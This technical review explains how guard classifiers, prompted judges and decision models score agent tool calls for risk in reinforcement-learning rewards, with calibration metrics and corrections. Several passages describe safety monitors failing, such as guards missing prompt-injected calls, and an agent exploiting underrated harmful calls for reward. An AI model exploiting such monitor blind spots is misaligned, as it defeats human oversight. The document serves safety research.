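# Guard classifier probabilities and prompted judge ratings as risk penalties in agent training

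## What a risk score does when an agent is trained

An AI agent is a language model that can act by issuing tool calls, which are short structured commands that other software carries out, for example to search a mailbox or run a program. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward counts only finished tasks, training does not favour finishing them carefully. One remedy is to have a second model score the agent's calls for risk, and to subtract a penalty based on that score from the reward.

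The second model is usually one of two kinds. A guard classifier is a model fine-tuned to label content or actions as safe or unsafe, and its label comes with a probability. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate risk, for instance from 1 to 5, without any training for that job. Probabilities and ratings carry different information and go wrong in different ways, even though they look interchangeable in a formula.

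### The reward in a simulated office

Suppose an agent works in a simulated office, where it can call tools to delete files from a shared drive and send money from the company's account. The simulator works out what each call would do and returns the result as text, so no real files or money are affected. In the terms of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each call is an action, and its result contributes to the agent's next observation. The user asks the agent to free up space on the drive.

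Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the agent tries this task several times. Training then reinforces the attempts that beat their group's average and discourages the rest, in proportion to the margin (the attempt's advantage). With a risk penalty, the reward of an attempt is

R = R_task − λ · s

where R_task measures how well the agent did the task, s is the risk score and λ is a weight that the developer picks. If an attempt contains several calls, the developer also has to decide whether s is their sum, their maximum or something else.

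Suppose an agent makes three attempts at freeing disk space. In the first, it permanently deletes last year's archive, which frees the space (task reward 1) and gets a risk score of 0.8. In the second, it lists the files and deletes only temporary ones (task reward 1, risk 0.1). In the third, it does nothing (0 and 0). Subtracting λ times the risk from the task reward gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0 when λ = 1. The careful attempt scores highest, but deleting the archive still scores higher than doing nothing, so training would reinforce the deletion in a group where no attempt found the careful way. With λ = 2, the rewards become −0.6, 0.8 and 0, and deleting the archive scores lower than doing nothing. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, criticises the fixed-weight formula because the outcome is sensitive to a hand-picked λ and a high-reward attempt can stay ahead even after breaking the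 safety limit. An older alternative is to adjust λ during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) did this for chat models, using separate reward and cost models and alternating between updates to λ and updates to the language model.

Training can go wrong when s is too low or too high. If the judge also gives the archive deletion 0.1, the first two attempts earn the same reward, and training does not reinforce the careful one over the other. If the judge gives the careful attempt 0.6, that attempt earns −0.2 at λ = 2, which is less than the reward for doing nothing, so the agent learns to leave the drive alone.

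### Where the score comes from

A guard classifier's probability comes from the scores it assigns to its possible labels. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes the usual method for language-model guards, which is to take the probabilities of one "unsafe" token and one "safe" token and normalize them. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single tool calls. Its guard reads a digest of what the agent has seen so far and the parameters of the agent's next call, then scores two continuations, "low_risk" and "high_risk". The guard needs the digest because the paper studies tools that are harmless for several turns and become harmful only on a particular final call, so whether a call is safe can depend on what came before it.

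A prompted judge needs a rating scale. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses one with five levels, where level 2 covers minor reversible actions and level 4 covers irreversible actions, security controls and system-level permissions. That scale rates each tool as a whole, but calls to the same tool can differ in risk, as when one deletes a temporary file and another deletes the archive. A judge that rates individual calls would therefore have to adapt the scale.

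A third, more recent source is the decision model, which takes a description of a situation and a set of typed questions, and returns probabilities over the possible answers without generating text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Jev can choose among named options, grade an input against a rubric, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tests several rivals, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity. Decision models appeal for training partly because they are cheap. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to reward a chat model, and the judge calls for a training run of 76,800 responses cost about two dollars.

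For one call in the office, a permanent deletion of the archive folder, the outputs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Output |
|---|---|
| Guard classifier | high_risk 0.83, low_risk 0.17 |
| Prompted judge, scale 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Decision model, "this call causes harm" | 0.71 |
| Decision model, same five-point scale | 1: 0.02, 2: 0.08, 3: 0.25, 4: 0.45, 5: 0.20 |

The developer can put the guard's 0.83 or the decision model's 0.71 directly into the formula as s. The developer has to convert the judge's 4 first, and dividing by 5 is one of many ways to do that.

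### Calibration and ranking

A risk score of 0.83 is meant to indicate that 83% of calls with that score turn out harmful. Scores are calibrated when they match the actual frequency of harm. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with weather forecasts: over many days with a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of them. Calibration describes averages over all cases with the same score and guarantees nothing about a single case.

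Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it. One sorts the scored cases into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of harmful cases, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |average score in b − share harmful in b|

Suppose a judge scored 100 calls. It gave 60 of them a score of 0.1, and 12 of those (20%) were harmful, a gap of 0.1. It gave the other 40 a score of 0.9, and 28 of those (70%) were harmful, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. The judge was too lenient in the low bin and too harsh in the high one, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses absolute gaps. The direction of the error matters a good deal for a penalty, so an ECE alone is not enough to approve a judge.

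Many papers compute ECE slightly differently, by comparing the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* does this for decisions inside agent loops. Gemma, a general model, was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98, an accuracy of 79% and an ECE of 19.1%. The worst system in the comparison was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.51, an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 26.6%. Jev's ECE was 6.8%.

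The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)², where y = 1 for a harmful case and y = 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better, and the 100 calls above give 0.202. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor separation. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers can train decision models with rewards based on proper scoring rules, which makes calibration part of the training goal.

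AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the 100-call example it is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. A model can also score below 0.5. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) measured 0.41 for LAYA, an open decision model, at spotting personal data about to leave a system.

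Calibration and ranking can come apart completely, as two invented scorers show on six calls:

| Call | Harmful? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files in a folder | no | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Save a copy of a report | no | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Pay an approved invoice | no | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Delete the only copy of a contract | yes | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Pay the same invoice again | yes | 0.05 | 0.5 |
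| Send money to an account named in a stranger's e-mail | yes | 0.06 | 0.5 |

Scorer A ranks every harmful call above every harmless one (AUROC 1), but its average score is 0.035 when half the calls are harmful, so its ECE is 0.465 with all six calls in one bin. Scorer B has an ECE of 0, but it ranks the calls no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). B still has the better Brier score, at 0.25 against 0.45 for A.

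As a penalty, A is too weak. With λ = 1 it never takes away more than 0.06, so a small gain in task reward outweighs any of the three harmful calls. A developer with labelled cases can repair that, since the order is intact and only the numbers need stretching, though temperature scaling, the simplest such correction, would not suffice here because it never moves a score across 0.5. Nothing repairs B. It subtracts the same amount from every attempt, and the comparison within the group cancels it out. (If the developer sums the scores over calls, B is worse than useless, because it then taxes tool use as such.)

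Real models come close to this. When Li asked Jev whether a cheap or a strong language model should handle a request, it chose "cheap" 99.5% of the time. It was right in half the cases, as any constant answer would be on that balanced set. Unlike scorer B, it also assigned high probabilities to its answers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.477.

### Probability, severity and confidence

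So far s has stood for the probability that a call is harmful or breaks a rule, but a risk score may also express how bad the harm would be. Security engineers estimate the two separately and multiply them. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* applies the same method to agents, defining risk as impact times likelihood. In the office, deleting an old log file without permission might have a 90% probability of being a rule violation and lose ten minutes of work. A transfer of $50,000 might have a 10% chance of being unauthorized. A guard classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels would give the log file deletion the higher score, while a prompted judge with a severity scale would give it to the transfer. Neither score is wrong, but an agent trained with the classifier's score as a penalty learns to avoid minor rule violations more than large transfers that may be unauthorized. A prompt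 that asks only for "risk" doesn't specify how the judge should combine likelihood and severity, and a rating isn't calibrated in the strict sense until someone has counted how often calls with that rating turn out harmful.

Confidence is a third quantity, the judge's certainty about its own verdict. Lee and colleagues define it for a yes/no question as max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Calls with p = 0.04 and p = 0.96 therefore have the same confidence, 0.96, and a developer who mistakenly used confidence as the penalty would penalize the safest calls as heavily as the most dangerous ones. This is an easy mistake because some decision models return a separate field called "confidence". Li found that LAYA's confidence field differed from its top probability by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.010 for Jev.

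A judge's confidence helps find its errors, but some errors are made with high confidence. Lee and colleagues looked for these in a set of chat responses with human labels. At a confidence threshold of 0.93, the judge Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe and never flagged a safe response as harmful. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the same benchmark was only 0.014. A well-calibrated judge can still miss many harmful responses, because one in 25 of the responses it scores at 0.04 is harmful, and there may be many responses with that score. Calibration also holds only for the mix of cases it was measured on, and training an agent deliberately changes that mix. If harmful calls with low scores earn more reward, they become more common, and a score of 0.04 then understates their risk.

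### How published work has used such judges

The sandbox in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) resembles the simulated office. It intercepts each tool call, runs it in simulation and returns the result. The reward rules depend on the type of request. The agent must make a well-formed call for a benign request, and must refuse a malicious one without making any call. Because the models kept trying to invoke tools without the expected markup, Sha and colleagues trained a second model, a rejection classifier, which decides whether a text is a refusal but does not estimate risk. For a sensitive request, the agent must first ask the user. The sandbox replies with a random yes or no, and the agent earns the reward only if it follows that answer.

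In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) built the reward from checklists covering the agent's choice of tools, its arguments, its final response and its helpfulness. Programs verify nearly all the items. For comparison, they trained the same agents on the verdict of a guard classifier, Qwen3Guard, with +1 for safe, −1 for unsafe and −0.5 for an attempt that hit the length limit. Of these designs, this comparison is the closest to the running example, though the verdict replaces the task reward instead of reducing it. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, training on the verdict cut the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 26.0%, while training on the checklists cut it to 15.9%. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the verdict produced an agent that scored zero on a test of ordinary tool use. Loye and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of a single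 yes or no. When asked to "clear unnecessary files", most of the comparison agents deleted files without checking first, while the agent trained on checklists asked for confirmation.

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) replaced scores for single attempts with pairwise comparisons. Their prompted judge sees two complete attempts at the same task and picks the safer and more appropriate one. With four attempts per task, each is compared with the other three and earns one point per win and half a point per tie, so this part of the reward ranges from 0 to 3. They argue that an agent that follows a planted instruction for a while and then stops may get the same single score as one that refuses at once, but comparing the two attempts directly makes the difference clear. Four attempts require six comparisons instead of four individual judgments, and the number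 of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

Other groups use reinforcement learning to train the guard instead of the agent. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) and *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) both present guards that check each call before it runs. *ToolSafe* also feeds the guard's verdict back to the agent so that it can reconsider. These guards are run-time protections, but a penalty in the office would also need a guard that judges each call in its context, and the papers' tests show that chat guards do this poorly. On calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in tool results tries to hijack the agent, *ToolSafe* reports that Qwen3Guard caught 1.7% of the unsafe calls and its own guard caught 89.5%. Where the user's request was itself malicious, Qwen3Guard caught 85%. *StepGuard* reports that some guards block too many harmless calls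 and others miss too many harmful ones.

None of these agents was trained on a task reward minus a graded risk score. Lee and colleagues did use a graded reward, 1 minus the probability of harm, but they applied it to chat responses to harmful prompts and compared it with yes/no verdicts, not with a three- or five-level scale. Two questions therefore remain open for the office agent. The first is how each kind of score affects learning, since a probability can distinguish almost any two attempts while a five-point rating gives many of them the same score. The second is whether the harmful calls that a judge underrates are spread across the scale or concentrated at 1 and 2, where the penalty is smallest and the agent has the most to gain.

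## Obtaining and calibrating a probability from a guard classifier

A guard classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by a category of harm. A developer can run the classifier once and use a short calculation to convert the scores it assigns to those two words into a probability of "unsafe". This probability is often badly calibrated, so the developer usually has to correct it before subtracting it from an agent's reward.

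### From label tokens to a probability

Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total. For a guard, only the label tokens matter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual formula, which repeats the division over the two labels alone:

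p(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe)

Suppose the office agent is about to delete the archive. The developer puts the call into the guard's own prompt template, runs the guard up to the point where its label would start, and finds a logit of 14.2 for "unsafe" and 12.6 for "safe". Between these two labels, the probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference in logits, 1.6, and equals 1 / (1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83. This difference is the log-odds of "unsafe", and we call it "the guard's logit" below. Developers can't get it from a hosted guard that returns only text.

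The formula ignores every other token the guard might have written. That is harmless if the two labels hold nearly all the probability, for instance 0.79 and 0.16. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, checked this for two general models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, told to reply only with an option code. The valid codes held a median of 99.7% of the probability for Qwen and practically all of it for Gemma. With the wrong template or the wrong spelling of a label, the labels' share could be tiny, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities is a poor measure of risk. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, add up the probabilities of each answer's spelling variants and record the total, which is a simple way to catch the problem.

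Labels can also be longer than one token, like the "low_risk" and "high_risk" of the tool-call guard in *Trust No Tool*. Yan and colleagues take the log-probability of each label given the input x, s_low = log P(low_risk | x) and s_high = log P(high_risk | x), where the log-probability of a label is the sum over its tokens. The risk score is then

r = e^s_high / (e^s_low + e^s_high)

In one example from Yan and colleagues, a tool has twice returned inconsistent checksums, and the agent is about to export a shared document with change tracking off and no confirmation. The guard gives r = 0.562, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.25 between the two log-probabilities, and rejects the call. The researchers use the training data to choose the rejection cut-off that best balances missed attacks against blocked harmless calls. They call this step calibration, but it doesn't make the scores match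 observed frequencies. With its best underlying model, the guard let through 4.2% of the malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of the harmless ones. Such a cut-off can work well even if far more or far fewer than 56% of the calls scored 0.56 are malicious. A penalty that uses r directly has no cut-off to compensate for that mismatch.

### Guards that reason first, and guards with three labels

Some guards write their reasoning before the label. The formula still works at the label's position, but its result then depends on the reasoning the guard has just written. If the text ends with "so this deletion is irreversible and nobody approved it", the next label is almost certain to be "unsafe", even if the argument was weak. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same effect in general models, where the final answer's tokens can carry artificially high confidence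 after written reasoning, whatever the quality of that reasoning.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two versions of a guard that moderates images and text. The version that gives only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%. In the version that reasons first, 99.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. When the guard could flag no more than 1% of harmless content, the reasoning version kept only about a tenth of its recall, because it had almost no intermediate scores where a stricter threshold could be set.

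A developer can get a graded score from a reasoning guard by running it several times on the same call and averaging the probabilities it assigns to "unsafe". If seven of ten runs give a probability near 1 and the other three give one near 0, the average is about 0.7. This average estimates the probability of "unsafe" over all the reasoning the guard could generate, but ten runs take ten times the compute per call.

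If a guard has a third label, its risk score depends on how that label is counted. The Aegis safety dataset, one of the benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' study, has a "Needs Caution" category for uncertain cases. Suppose a guard with such a label gives a call probabilities of 0.30 for safe, 0.45 for caution and 0.25 for unsafe. The risk score is 0.25 if caution counts as safe, 0.70 if it counts as risky, and 0.475 if it counts half. For search results graded on a four-level relevance scale, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, add the probabilities of the top two grades because the human assessors' standard counts those two as relevant. A guard's score should likewise add the probabilities of exactly the labels that the human standard treats as harmful, because otherwise nobody can check the score against that standard.

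### How well guards are calibrated

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guards: three generations of Meta's Llama-Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, two HarmBench classifiers, MD-Judge and WildGuard. They used twelve benchmarks, including seven sets of user prompts, four sets of model responses and one set of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safety training. They computed ECE from confidence in the top label, with 15 bins.

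On user prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench-Llama. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, and every guard's average exceeded that. ECE also varied widely between datasets, with WildGuard at 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

For Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, the plots show most predictions at a confidence between 90% and 100%. An appendix lists both Aegis guards and MD-Judge as exceptions to this overconfidence. The Llama-Guard models mostly err towards leniency. On WildGuardMix benchmark prompts, the first Llama-Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones, while Llama-Guard3 missed 34.9% and wrongly flagged 4.4%. On HarmBench responses, however, Llama-Guard3 wrongly flagged 35.3% of the safe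 ones and missed only 3.7% of the unsafe ones.

Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The other guards' ECE ranged from 40.4% to 69.3%. ECE was lower on the responses to the same attacks, at 12.1% to 30.8%. Calibration was no worse on longer attack prompts than on short ones, so Liu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the attacks rather than to prompt length.

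Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. The subsets are small (62 and 33 responses), so the exact figures are uncertain, but ECE varied widely across response models for all nine guards. Training changes how an agent writes, so the guard is in effect scoring a new response model, and a calibration check from the start of training may no longer hold.

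In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced model responses with a single space and had the guards classify the response. An empty response is harmless, yet Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's prompt was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe. Its output depended largely on the prompt. If a guard does the same with an agent's tool calls, its score reflects the user's request more than the call. All attempts in a GRPO group share the request, so the part of the penalty due to the request cancels out.

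These benchmarks contain only chat prompts and responses, not tool calls, and the guards date from 2024 or before. Newer guards still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard and the more recent Qwen3Guard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but have less reliable confidence estimates. The paper's own guard has the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. It uses a different kind of language model (masked diffusion) and scores the content under each label.

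### When a continuous score is nearly binary

Many guards produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, which is known as saturation. This happens because the formula that converts logits to probabilities flattens at both ends. A logit of 6 gives a probability of 0.998, and a logit of 9 gives 0.9999. The logits clearly separate two such calls, but with λ = 1 their penalties differ by only about 0.002, and almost any difference in task reward outweighs that. Rounding the stored probabilities can erase the difference, so it is better to store the logits.

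A guard that is always right should give scores near 0 and 1, but saturation is a fault when confident verdicts are wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore reports, alongside ECE, the share of examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's share is substantially higher than that of the paper's own guard. Qwen3Guard's verdicts also served as the comparison reward in *RUBAS*, where the suspected problem was that a yes/no reward is too coarse. Replacing those verdicts with the guard's probabilities would help little if nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

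### Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct calibration. The developer divides the logits by one number, the temperature T, before computing the probability. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

| Guard's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
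| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

At T = 4, the probabilities for the calls with logits 6 and 9 differ by 0.09 instead of 0.002, which is a large enough difference for training to use. The developer chooses T using labelled examples that the guard was not trained on, picking the value that makes their correct labels most probable (formally, the value that minimizes the average of −log p for the correct label).

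As a side effect, the penalty for a call in the top row rises from 0 to 0.18. If the developer sums the scores at λ = 1, an attempt with ten such calls loses 1.8, which is more than the reward for finishing the task. If T = 4 fits the data, 18% of those calls are harmful and the penalty is justified. If T was fitted to other data, the developer may be penalizing harmless calls.

Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias toward one label without using labeled data. The developer runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. Llama-Guard3, for example, rates a blank prompt as safe with 90.5% probability. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input and rescales the results to sum to 1. If Llama-Guard3 scores a prompt at 0.30 unsafe, the division gives 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16 for unsafe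 and 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77 for safe, and rescaling gives 0.80 unsafe. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can move a score across 0.5. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for agent traces and chat, uses contextual calibration as a baseline and describes the blank input as a test for a default preference between the labels.

Liu and colleagues tried both methods. They fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it everywhere. The average ECEs, in percent, were:

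| Guard | Prompts, raw | Temperature | Contextual | Responses, raw | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
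| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

Calibration corrections produce small gains. Temperature scaling improved eight of nine guards on responses, by at most 3.3 points, and made MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident, worse. Contextual calibration improved five of six guards on prompts but made seven of nine worse on responses. No correction brought any guard's average calibration error below 10%.

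Contextual calibration can increase a classifier's calibration error, as it did for WildGuard on one set of prompts. WildGuard rates a blank prompt as 99.5% safe, so the correction pushes every score strongly towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI moderation set, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe. Testing only on unsafe prompts would therefore have made the correction look nearly perfect.

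Temperature scaling worked better when Liu and colleagues refitted it for the three Llama-Guards on 100 examples from the training half of WildGuardMix, the benchmark they then tested on. On the benchmark's prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. On responses, Llama-Guard3's ECE fell from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it to 13.0%. This suggests that a hundred labelled tool calls from an agent's own environment would be more useful for calibration than several hundred chat prompts, though Liu and colleagues did not test tool calls.

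Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. With x as the guard's logit, the corrected score is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

where the slope a stretches or squeezes the scores and the intercept b moves them all up or down. For two labels, temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0. Contextual calibration is the case a = 1, with b taken from the blank input. Platt scaling can rescue scorer A from the earlier example, whose six scores ran from 0.01 to 0.06 in the right order. With a = 5 and b = 16.6, picked by hand, the three harmless calls get 0.00, 0.05 and 0.31 and the three harmful ones 0.67, 0.87 and 0.94. An automatic fit on six perfectly separated calls would go further and raise a without limit until every score was 0 or 1, so such a fit needs more data than this.

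Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, used Platt scaling to calibrate risk scores for agents' planned tool calls. The scores come from a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a guard, which uses nine features of a plan, including the number of steps, the total cost and whether any step is irreversible or deletes something. Platt scaling, fitted on about 60 plans, cut the ECE on 128 test plans from 0.085 to 0.013. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function instead of the formula above, reached 0.012, but the paper prefers Platt scaling because the more flexible method could fit noise in so few plans.

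An ECE of 0.013 is far better than any in the table, but it comes from an easier test. Templates generated all the plans, so the test plans closely resemble the ones used for fitting. With 15 bins, each bin holds only about nine plans on average. The reported splits of 300, 63 and 128 plans total 491, but the dataset has 428. If some plans are in more than one split, the reported ECE is too low. *NEXUS* shows that the procedure works on structured tool calls, but not that a language-model guard would be as accurate on calls from a live agent.

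### What a correction cannot repair

With two labels, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope preserve the order of the calls, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are three labels. If the guard gives a harmful transfer the same logit as a routine file listing, both still get the same penalty after calibration. If the guard doesn't detect a kind of harm, the remedy is a better guard or more context in its input.

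*NEXUS* also illustrates this. At a cut-off of 0.70, the well-calibrated scorer caught 38% of the unsafe test plans on its own, with no false alarms. Fixed rules, such as limits on budget and permissions, caught 94%. The scorer's nine features barely reflect whether a plan exceeds its budget, so rescaling the scores cannot add that information.

A correction holds only for the mix of cases it was fitted on. About 80% of the *NEXUS* test plans are unsafe. Suppose a developer fits a correction on such a mix and then applies it to an agent that makes harmful calls 5% of the time. If harmful and harmless calls otherwise look the same as before, the odds for each score must be multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, (0.05/0.95) / (0.80/0.20) = 0.013. A call scored at 0.50 then has a true probability of about 1.3%. The developer can fix this by lowering b by 4.3, but this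 requires a decent estimate of the new base rate, which keeps changing during training.

### Decision models of late 2026

Decision models such as Jev return probabilities directly, so the developer has no logits to read. TypeSafe calls Jev's training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but has not published the reward or the training data. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. Two of the open systems in the review add the Brier score to their training loss, and several read the probability from label tokens, as a guard's user would. In one comparison on scam calls, a model fine-tuned to write its answer reached an AUROC of 0.950 through its label tokens, and a matched decision model reached 0.972. After temperature scaling, both had an ECE of 0.050. A guard with a fitted temperature may therefore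 perform almost as well as a decision model of the same size.

Jev's outputs are given to two decimal places. One study in the review found values from 0.01 to 1.00 and no zeros in 2.4 million answers. On a different task, Zhuang and colleagues got exact zeros and ones for 1,006 of 2,786 items, and 158 of these disagreed with the human label. Steps of 0.01 are fine enough for a penalty with λ around 1, but too coarse for harms rarer than one in a hundred. An exact zero has no finite logit, so Zhuang and colleagues clip it to one in a million before applying Platt scaling.

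Jev's calibration depends on the form of the question. Deußer and colleagues ran it on 37 datasets. When Jev chose among options, its ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers. On single yes/no questions, its ECE was 0.052, with scores slightly too low. When they asked about many rare labels at once, its probabilities were far too high, averaging 0.209 when the labels applied in only 4.1% of cases. A developer who asks separately whether a call deletes data, leaks data, spends money and so on, and adds up the answers, could get a similarly inflated total. Jev's scores were too low on a set of 116 prompts, some of which contained prompt injections (planted instructions meant to hijack a model). It ranked the prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but gave half of the injections scores below 0.5. Platt scaling is designed to correct this kind of error.

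Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on questions whose true probability follows from the problem, for instance from stated counts. Here the order was reversed, with yes/no answers off by 0.08 on average and choices between "True" and "False" off by 0.24. The larger error arose mostly because Jev gave too high a probability when the true one was above one half. The two results are compatible because most benchmark questions have one right answer, so a confident choice is usually correct, while Porcedda's events are uncertain by construction. Given what the judge can see, whether an unfamiliar payment is authorized is often uncertain too, which favours the yes/no form for a risk penalty.

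A classifier's probabilities for related questions should also be consistent. Li and colleagues asked Jev whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, and the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general model whose probabilities were read from its first token, the sum was off by 0.293, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. With such a model, the penalty for a call depends heavily on whether the developer asks if the call is harmful or if it is harmless. The developer should therefore choose one wording and calibrate the probabilities obtained with it.

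Zhuang and colleagues tested whether decision models' probabilities agree with human grades, using search results that assessors had rated for relevance. None of the seven models tested, including the decision models Jev, Cloudflare's Clef-flash and Perplexity's pplx-decider, was calibrated as delivered. Of the results that Jev scored above 0.9, 66% were relevant. Platt scaling, fitted on 2,257 items from one year, cut Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) on a later year's data from 0.211 to 0.100. It also nearly removed the effect of wording. Across eight phrasings of the question, Jev's Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322 before scaling. Afterwards, the score for every phrasing was within 0.01 of the score for the main one.

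The same fitted correction made calibration worse on four collections from new domains, where Jev's average ECE rose from 0.175 to 0.206. Those collections still consist of search results with relevance labels, whereas a developer who fits a correction on chat moderation and applies it to tool calls changes both the material and the meaning of the label.

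## Obtaining a rating from a prompted model

The developer who writes a judge's prompt chooses how many levels the rating scale has, whether to label them with numbers or words, and whether to describe each one. The developer also decides whether the judge reasons before answering and how many answers to collect. These choices affect how often different calls get the same rating, and how often the same call gets a different rating when rated again.

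### How long the scale should be

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on every scale. The study measured agreement between the average model score and the average human score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On the 25 toxicity items, whose scores are the closest in the study to risk ratings, it was 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834.

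These differences are small given how few items there were, and the choice of judge mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The study also allowed fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the shortest scale, so it tested the range of the numbers but not how many distinct levels a scale should have.

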